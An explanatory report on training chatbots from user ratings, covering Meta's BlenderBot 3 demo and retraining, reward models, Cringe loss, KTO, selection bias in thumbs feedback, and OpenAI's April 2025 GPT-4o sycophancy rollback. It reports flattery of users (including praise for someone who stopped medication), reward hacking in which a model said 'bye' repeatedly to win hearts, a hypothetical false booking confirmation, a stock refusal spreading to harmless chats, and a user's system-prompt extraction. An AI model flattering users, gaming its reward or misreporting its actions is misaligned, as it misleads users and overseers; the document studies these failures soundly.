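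The demo opened on Friday 5 August. By Monday the chatbot had told Popular Science that Jews were too influential. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) reports that it had also denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election and claimed to be a plumber. The Media Leader's *Meta's new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022) reproduces a tweet by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, who said that one reply came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation". If so, nothing from his earlier sessions had prompted it.

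Such replies had several possible sources. Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, a language model whose training text included Reddit discussions, and ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* noted that chatbots of this kind draw on large amounts of public online data. BlenderBot 3 could also search the web before answering, and it sometimes copied details from the results. Users could influence its replies too. Meyer found that it called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "a good businessman" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. A model with fixed weights can produce both answers because the conversation affects the reply.

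The released model had learned from some members of the public, since its training data included conversations between players of LIGHT, an earlier text-adventure game. Visitors to the demo could influence only later versions. Shuster and colleagues warned that some visitors would try to teach the chatbot misinformation or toxic behaviour, and wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying how those conversations affected its safety.

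### Rating buttons and safety filters

Users who gave a chatbot message a thumbs-down could choose a reason from a menu: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then gave a scripted apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Xu and colleagues trained on the thumb ratings and the reasons but left the written comments to other researchers.

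The rating buttons were a compromise. A written correction gives developers far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but Shuster and colleagues feared that asking for detail would put people off using the chatbot. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), Meta's companion study of the demo's design, also treats the interface as likely to affect how readily people give feedback.

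Before a reply appeared, a separate program called a safety classifier judged whether it was safe, and a second check looked for words on a list. If either check flagged the reply, or if the user's message looked unsafe, the software changed the subject instead. It had prepared answers for a few topics, including self-harm and covid.

The offensive replies had passed these checks. The classifier had been trained on Wikipedia comments and on conversations in which paid crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot, but the public wrote differently. Xu and colleagues later tested it on labelled messages from the demo, using a score that penalizes both missed unsafe messages and false alarms, where 100 is perfect. The original classifier scored 51.4, and a retrained one scored 98.4.

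The comparison is biased toward the new classifier, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one the old classifier had missed. Xu and colleagues write that performance on the four standard public datasets was unaffected, but the score on one of them, a collection of adversarial messages from crowdworkers, fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

Meta kept its demo running, although Microsoft had taken Tay offline. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, said on 8 August that the offensive responses were painful to see but that public demos were necessary for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, or about 290 of the 260,000 she cited.

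This figure understates how often the chatbot offended, because most people didn't rate most messages. When Meta later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample, they found 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged. Pineau also noted that users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, though many evidently did so anyway.

### How good were the users' ratings?

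Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, meaning that they had tested the chatbot's limits or sent it toxic messages. This label depends on an arbitrary threshold, since a conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. A single flag was therefore enough in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages.

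With a threshold of 5%, 26% of conversations counted as adversarial. The share was 42% at a threshold of 2% and 47% at 1%. The classifier made mistakes, and a serious question about a sensitive subject could trigger it.

Before the launch, Meta attracted its first users through a small advertising campaign, and their conversations were much less adversarial than later ones. After the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg. The 30% figure therefore describes visitors to a much-publicised Meta demo and may not hold for other chatbots.

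Three paid raters also judged each user message, with the majority deciding. They rated 66% of users' messages good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. The users' share was 75% in standard conversations and 46% in adversarial ones. Even in standard conversations, then, a quarter of users' messages were poor examples for a chatbot to copy, often because the user had ignored what the chatbot had just said.

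Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 2% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to another 2%. To check how reliable these ratings were, Xu and colleagues asked the paid raters to judge messages from each group.

| What the user did | Number of chatbot messages | Share that paid raters judged good |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
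| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Meta learned little from a thumbs-up, which raised the chance that a paid rater would approve of a message by only seven percentage points, because most messages were good anyway. A thumbs-down was far more informative but still unreliable. Paid raters judged about 49% of disliked messages good, a figure weighted by how often users chose each reason for the dislike.

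These disagreements do not prove the users wrong. A user knew what she meant to ask, while an outsider may not notice that a fluent reply missed the point. People also differ about what is rude.

The agreement rate also depends on how crowdworkers' votes are counted. In an earlier check on a smaller version of the chatbot, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes. But they counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which is a looser standard than a majority vote.

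Hostile users explain only a small part of the disagreement between users and paid raters. Of the messages users flagged as inappropriate, raters judged 44% to be good in standard conversations, where few users should be hostile, and 50% in adversarial ones. A thumbs-up was still somewhat informative in adversarial conversations, where raters approved of 81% of liked messages and 77% of unrated ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback from people who were rude to the chatbot was genuine.

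### From ratings to training examples

Only about 4% of messages had ratings, so Meta needed a way to label the rest. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, 22,928 judgements from paid raters and several existing collections of safe and unsafe messages. They also tried removing ratings from users who often disagreed with the model's predictions.

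A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was right 80.7% of the time on messages where three paid raters had agreed. One trained only on paid judgements was right 88.8% of the time. A model trained on 1,931 paid judgements was slightly better than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. Adding the user ratings to the full set of paid judgements made hardly any difference.

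The test favoured the paid raters, so it may understate the value of the users' many ratings. It measured how well each reward model predicted the verdicts of crowdworkers, who had all followed the same instructions. A reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might better predict what users like, which the test did not measure.

The reward model could now label every message in the collection as good or bad. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages. Bad messages are harder to learn from, because a thumbs-down doesn't include a better answer to imitate. For these, the researchers used the Cringe loss, a method that Adolphs, Gao and colleagues had developed at Meta (*The CRINGE Loss*, 2022).

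Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and the chatbot answers, "That's great!" A language model builds a reply one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. The Cringe loss works through the bad reply in the same order:

1. At each position, it takes the score of the token that the chatbot actually used. At the second word this is "great".
2. It looks at the model's other highest-scoring tokens for that position and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. This might be "terrible".
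3. It compares the two scores and adjusts the weights to push the bad token's score below that of the alternative.

If *b* is the score of the bad token and *a* the score of the alternative, the penalty is

loss = ln(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 3.05 when "great" scores three points higher than "terrible", and 0.05 when it scores three points lower. Training therefore has a large effect on bad tokens that still score higher than the alternative and little effect on those that already score lower. A developer adds this penalty to the usual one for good examples, with a weight that sets how much the bad examples count.

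An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of a bad token without specifying a replacement, and it can raise the probability of other unwanted tokens. The Cringe loss compares the bad token with another to which the model gives a high probability, using that token in place of the missing correction. The method therefore depends on the substitute being a good one. If the other likely tokens are "awesome" and "wonderful", the comparison won't make a sympathetic reply more likely. The method also penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless ones such as "That's".

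Adolphs and colleagues recommend repeating the process. After the first round, the new model writes fresh replies to the old prompts, the reward model labels them, and the developer trains again with these examples added. This helps because a retrained model makes different mistakes from those in the original data.

### Which use of the data worked best?

Xu and colleagues compared ways of using the conversations. They ran their experiments on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights because using the full model would have cost much more. They measured the share of replies that the reward model classed as good, and scored from 0 to 100 how much the words of each reply overlapped with reference answers from members of the research lab.

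| Training data | Replies the reward model classed as good | Word overlap with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Other public dialogue datasets added | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages, by imitation | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the chatbot's own messages, by imitation | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Thumbs predicted by a reward model trained on users' ratings only | 89.5% | 16.78 |
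| Predicted thumbs-up only, from the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The text of the paper gives 90.4% for the second round, which is the figure for the first.)

Imitating the users made the chatbot worse. This was the closest Meta came to testing the popular idea of a chatbot that picks up its users' way of talking. The poor quality of many user messages and the difference between a user's role and a chatbot's could both help explain the result.

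Using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly raised the first score by less than two points and lowered the second. The ratings covered too few messages and included too many doubtful labels. The larger gain came from a reward model that learned the general pattern of the ratings and applied it to all the messages. This provided many more examples and reduced the effect of some individual errors.

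The first score needs caution because it comes from the same reward model that labelled the training examples. A chatbot could raise its score by learning that model's mistakes. The full version of the reward model was wrong about one message in eight in its own test.

The 89.5% is somewhat more convincing than the figures below it, because the reward model that labelled those examples was trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the one that graded them was also trained on paid raters' judgments. It suggests that users' ratings alone can produce 6.2 points of the 7.1-point gain in the first round. Both reward models were still trained on users' ratings, so they would have shared some errors. Word overlap with reference answers is a more independent check, and it also improved, but only by about one point between the original model and the second round. It is a crude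 measure, since a good reply can use entirely different words from the reference answer.

The table also shows that adding the bad examples to the good ones raised the first score by only 0.1 points but improved word overlap from 16.64 to 17.48.

### Did people prefer the new version?

To test the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on, had each version write replies, and asked crowdworkers to rate them. The crowdworkers judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good. The share rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. The version trained for three rounds became BlenderBot 3x.

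Bad replies fell from about one in seven to one in eighteen, which is a large improvement. This gap of nine percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each conversation supplied only one reply. But the researchers chose only conversations with safe content, so the result applies to friendly users. The judges were also crowdworkers, like the people whose judgments helped train the reward model, and the two groups may share tastes that the wider public does not.

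Meta therefore also tried both versions on the public website. In 957 conversations, the share of messages that users gave a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% with the old version to 3.47% with the new one, and the share given a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Organic users thus leaned the same way as the crowdworkers, but the improvement was less uniform. They flagged fewer of the new version's messages as off topic but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive. At the usual length of conversation, differences of this size amount to a handful of messages.

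Users' ratings were only one cause of the improvement. The labels came from a reward model that had also learned from thousands of judgements by paid raters. For the second round, the researchers added handwritten rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had overlooked. They also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages, and ignored labels for which the reward model's confidence was below 80%. The results include no full-sized version trained on users' ratings alone, so the human evaluation cannot separate the public's contribution from that of the paid raters and the researchers.

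### Hostile conversations needed a different lesson

The training did not make the smaller model safer. Xu and colleagues sorted conversations into four levels of hostility and used the retrained safety classifier to judge the replies. In the most hostile group, the classifier rated 64.2% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 59.8% after training on predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though the reward model had learned from collections of safe and unsafe messages. The results at the other levels hardly changed.

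Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a single label of good or bad combines safety with other qualities, such as relevance and sense. Only about one in a hundred of the chatbot's messages was inappropriate, so a model could greatly improve its overall score without becoming any safer. Second, the reward model may have labelled some unsafe messages good, and training would then have encouraged them.

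A more direct approach is to find the unsafe replies and train against them with the Cringe loss. This raised safety in the most hostile group only to 64.8% and made the chatbot's other answers worse. The share of replies that the reward model classed as good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the chatbot often produced incoherent text. It had learned what to avoid in difficult conversations but had too few examples of what to write instead.

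The researchers then supplied the missing examples. In each conversation that had led to an unsafe reply, they replaced the reply with a polite suggestion to change the subject, and trained the model to imitate it. Safety in the most hostile group jumped to 99.4%. But with a single stock sentence as the target, the model began to use it in harmless conversations too, and the reward model classed only 39.7% of its replies as good.

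To fix this, the researchers first varied the wording of the polite refusal and had it mention the subject the user had raised, which brought the share of good replies back up to 87.7%. They then added harmless conversations in which the refusal counted as a bad reply, so that the Cringe loss discouraged it there. The resulting model gave safe replies in 99.6% of the most hostile cases and returned to the earlier score of 90.4%.

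A safety classifier will naturally rate a sentence that changes the subject as safe, and the researchers had used the same classifier to find the unsafe replies. The 99.6% therefore means that the model had learned when to change the subject. It is weak evidence that the model could answer a hostile user well, or help a sincere user with a serious question about a sensitive topic.

Xu and colleagues conclude that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses than its predecessor in challenging situations, but their evidence is weaker for the full-sized model than for the small one. The training steps they list for the full-sized model do not include the polite refusals. The crowdworkers saw only safe conversations, in which inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. On the public website, the share of messages that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.15% to 0.07%, probably a difference of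 only a few messages.

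## How does a thumbs-up change a model?

Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on examples that its reward model had labelled. Reinforcement learning instead trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a later team at Meta used this method to train a version of the company's assistant on "love reactions", the heart emoji that users can leave on an answer. A heart works like a thumbs-up, but there is no matching button for disapproval.

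### From a click to a prediction

A logged rating consists of the conversation so far (*x*), the answer (*y*) and the rating itself (*f*), which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Users left hearts on only about one message in a thousand, and Han and colleagues counted all messages without one as 0. They then raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, about 100 times the natural rate.

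The reward model reads *x* and *y* and produces a number, *r*. The logistic function σ turns this number into *p*, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up:

*p* = σ(*r*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*)).

An *r* of 0 means 50%, an *r* of 2 means 88%, and an *r* of −2 means 12%. Training compares the prediction with what the user did, using the logistic loss:

loss = −*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*).

Since *f* is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms applies to each rating. If the reward model predicted an 88% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.13 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 2.13 if they pressed thumbs-down. Training reduces the average loss, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights.

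Han and colleagues found that their scoring model predicted hearts well. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

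### From a score to a new model

Developers combine approval with other rewards in a total, *R*:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Each *r* is one reward, such as helpfulness, safety or approval, and each *w* is the weight the developer gives it. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximises

average *R*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the earlier model it started from. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to conversation *x*. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted:

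KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Both averages are taken over answers written by the model being trained. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model favours answers its predecessor would seldom have given. The penalty strength, β, sets how much this divergence counts against the reward. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO*, without a penalty a model could raise its reward at the expense of other qualities, such as grammatical text.

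This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

π* is the best possible model, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

An invented example shows what the weights do. Someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An accurate answer, which names the flaw, scores 0.8 on the primary reward (a measure of quality) and 0.4 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the totals are

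accurate: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9*w*.

The flattering answer wins once 0.5*w* is greater than 0.3, which means once *w* exceeds 0.6. Suppose these are the only two answers, the earlier model gave each of them half the time, and β is 0.1. The solution above then gives these probabilities:

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Total for the accurate answer | Total for the flattering answer | Probability of the flattering answer |
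|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 62% |

With a weight of 0.5 on approval, the accurate answer still has the higher total, but the user gets the flattering one more than a third of the time, about eight times as often as with no weight on approval. A weaker penalty makes the switch to flattery more abrupt. With β at 0.01, the flattering answer's probability rises from under 1% at a weight of 0.5 to over 99% at 0.7.

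The threshold also depends on the other rewards. If the developer halves the weight of the primary reward, flattery earns the higher reward once *w* exceeds 0.3, even with the approval signal unchanged. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a signal from users' ratings, weakened the primary reward.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of their model that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weights played the same role as in the sum above, though each reward had its own set of prompts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public.

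| Result | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row comes from people's habit of leaving a heart as they finished a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to users who had typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

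The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

### Why a comparison teaches more than a single rating

Paid raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two scores:

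probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the rater chose. Anything that affects both answers equally, such as a boring topic or a rater's bad mood, cancels out.

When users rate single responses, the effect of the prompt's topic doesn't cancel out as it does when they compare two responses to the same prompt. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-ups come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-downs from coding prompts. A reward model could predict many of these ratings from the topic alone, without learning what separates good code from bad.

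If the reward model gave higher scores to answers on a popular topic, the direct harm would be small, because the assistant can't choose what people ask, and adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt doesn't change their relative probabilities. But the reward model could also learn to favor features that are common in answers on that topic, such as a chatty tone, and reward them in answers about code.

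Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each thumbs-down by the odds that its prompt would come from the thumbs-up data. A thumbs-down on a type of coding prompt gets a weight of one quarter if only a fifth of the ratings on that type are positive, and a weight of four if four-fifths are. The weighted thumbs-downs then cover roughly the same mix of topics as the thumbs-ups.

They also prove that, for any two scores, the loss on a paired comparison is smaller than the sum of the logistic losses on the same two answers rated separately:

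−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) < −ln σ(*r*₁) − ln σ(−*r*₂).

Training on single ratings therefore also limits the paired loss if the approved and disapproved answers come from the same mix of prompts.

Long conversations also make a thumbs-up harder to interpret, because a user who gives one to the tenth answer may be rating the third, or the whole conversation. Han and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two. They took a public dataset of comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

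However, the experiment was easier than the real task. The labels came from people who had seen both answers, and the approved and rejected answers covered the same mix of prompts, neither of which is true of clicks from the public.

### Training on single ratings with KTO

Companies mostly have single ratings, because users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the assistant on these ratings without a separate reward model. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

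KTO measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

The loss then depends on the rating:

after a thumbs-up: λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(*g* − *z*))]

after a thumbs-down: λ₀ × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *g*))].

The reference point, *z*, is the model's overall drift, the KL divergence defined earlier. The program estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and uses zero if the estimate is negative. In KTO, β controls how quickly further changes stop mattering, and is usually 0.1. The weights λ₁ and λ₀ set how much thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs count.

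At the start *g* and *z* are both zero, and with both weights at 1 every rating has a loss of 0.5. If training makes an approved answer ten times as likely while *z* stays at zero, *g* rises to 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. Making a disapproved answer a tenth as likely lowers the loss by the same amount. A crude change that makes approved answers more likely but also moves the model far from its starting point will raise *z* too, which cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers.

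The weights can correct for an imbalance in the ratings. If users give ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making each thumbs-up count ten to fifteen times as much as a thumbs-down.

KTO also largely ignores ratings that are very hard to fit, because its loss levels off at both ends. This helps when someone has pressed the wrong button, but it can discard a correct rating that is especially important for training. When users disagree about the answers to a prompt, the default settings favour the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

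They compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs pairs of answers. A model trained with KTO on only one answer per prompt, and 72% less data, beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure had a margin of error of almost four points, so this is better evidence that KTO can match DPO than that it beats it. Jung and colleagues found that on another dataset KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. Both papers used ratings from relabelled research datasets and another AI model as the judge, so neither comparison shows how well KTO works with ratings from real users.

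### Who presses the button?

Suppose 1,000 people read each of two answers. On answer A, 4% press thumbs-up and 1% press thumbs-down. On answer B, 2% press each. Recorded approval, the share of ratings that are positive, is 80% for A and 50% for B. But 950 of A's readers and 960 of B's left no rating. Depending on what they thought, the share of all readers who liked A could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, and for B from 2% to 98%, so B may be the more popular answer.

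Counting silence as a 0, as Han and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. A then scores 4% and B 2%, so their order doesn't change. But an answer with 5% thumbs up and 5% thumbs down would score 5% and beat A, even though only half of its ratings are positive. How the developer treats silence can therefore determine which answer the reward model learns to score higher.

Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, because whether someone gives a rating depends on what the rating would have been. If *q* is the share of users who are satisfied, *u* the share of satisfied users who rate, and *d* the share of dissatisfied users who rate, then

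recorded approval = *qu* / [*qu* + (1 − *q*)*d*].

Recorded approval equals *q* only when *u* and *d* are the same or when everyone agrees. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a system with 34% recorded approval and an estimated true quality of 83%. By the formula, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The figures come from an earlier publication describing the same correction method, so they are not independent evidence that it works.

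Public data on BlenderBot 3 allow a rough comparison. Its recorded approval works out to 48%, while paid raters judged 83% of its messages good. Differences in taste may explain part of the gap.

Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate overall user satisfaction by grouping conversations by topic, estimating how likely people in each group are to leave a rating, and weighting the groups by how common they are. They tested this on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' satisfaction and a program to decide which users left no rating. The simple average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them. Without those estimates, the errors were 22 to 33 points.

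Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. This unevenness matters because an error that affected every kind of answer equally would have little effect on training. A reward model trained on hearts learns when people feel like leaving one as well as which answers they like.

### What a rating cannot show

Even if every user rated every answer honestly, the ratings would not capture an answer's later effects. Someone who gets persuasive advice to leave a job may press thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a year later, but the log will still show a 1. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this myopia and list it among the reasons feedback can reward harmful answers.

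Han and colleagues tried to choose a signal linked to longer-term use. Among new users, a ten-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people may also return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

Users cannot penalise mistakes they don't notice. A student who asks for the date of a battle may approve of a wrong answer because she doesn't know the right one. Williams and colleagues also point to actions users can't see. If an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails, the user sees only what the assistant writes about it. If it falsely confirms the booking, she may well give it a thumbs-up, which will look the same as one for a real ticket. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found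 in *LLM Hypnosis* that training on approval can change the factual claims a model makes, not just its style.

A click also doesn't show why the user made it. A user may press thumbs-up because the answer solved a problem or agreed with them, because the conversation was over, or because they want to teach the model something harmful. Disapproval is just as ambiguous. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely leave a heart on an answer that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

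## Why did GPT-4o begin to flatter its users in April 2025?

Like Meta, OpenAI combined a reward for users' approval with other rewards meant to offset its faults. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the other rewards didn't offset those faults enough, and ChatGPT flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI has published two explanations, and journalists and lawyers have since added accounts that don't entirely agree with either.

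### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and engineering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

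Staff watched the early usage figures and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives the model before a conversation. On Monday 28 April they began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not publish the two system prompts, but a user extracted them, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side. The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, at first blamed the old instructions for the behaviour. The company later said that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers told Willison that the line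 had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap that OpenAI could apply overnight because it did not change the model's weights.

### What the flattery looked like

Some of the best-known examples are comic. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reproduces an exchange in which another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that" than they realized. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes a user who chose to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats in a thought experiment. ChatGPT told them that this was not wrong, "just revealing".

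In a more worrying exchange, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly congratulated them on standing up for themselves. It endorsed a suspicion, took the user's side in a quarrel and praised a rash decision, which is most of what OpenAI later said the update had done.

These examples show how bad the answers could be, but not how often ChatGPT gave them. Once the flattery became a joke, people baited the chatbot with absurd questions and posted the funniest results. As with Tay, the screenshots also leave out anything the user had typed earlier, and ChatGPT's answers could also depend on saved memories and personal instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the version from everyone is better evidence that the fault was widespread.

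### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had adjusted ChatGPT's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback", without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Three days later, OpenAI gave a longer and more tentative account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

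One of these changes was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

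The thumbs-based reward fits this explanation easily, since adding a reward reduces the influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same. It is harder to see how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward, and OpenAI does not explain. Perhaps memory and fresher data gave the model more to flatter people with, such as a user's hopes for a new business, but that is a guess.

The two explanations also seem to differ on whether training on user ratings was new. On 29 April, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. On 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on that feedback. Willison was surprised that this use appeared to be new, because the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

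Both statements could be true. OpenAI may have used ratings to choose good answers for the model to imitate, and turned them into a reward only in April. In that case, the company was trying something new on hundreds of millions of people. Or it may already have had one reward that drew on the ratings and added another, which would mean it had rewarded approval for some time and then began rewarding it more strongly.

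OpenAI has left out most of what an outsider would need to test its explanation:

- what the primary reward measures, and how much weight each reward had before and after the update
- how many ratings it used, who gave them, and whether it filtered them
- whether it trained a reward model on the ratings first, as Meta did
- how many people took part in the A/B test, for how long, and how strongly they preferred the new version
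- how often each version gave sycophantic answers
- any experiment that separates the effect of one change from the effects of the others

The last item would be the most informative. Three changes can be switched on or off in eight combinations. If OpenAI trained all eight versions and scored each for sycophancy, it could see whether the thumbs-based reward caused the sycophancy by itself, caused it only in combination with another change, or had little effect. OpenAI may already have some of this evidence, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes. Outsiders can't run the experiment without the model's weights and the ratings.

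Some press reports left out the qualifications. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) says the problem "seemed to stem from" the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and doesn't mention memory, data or the primary reward. The buttons are the most plausible single cause, but OpenAI has never said that they were enough by themselves.

### Approval counted twice

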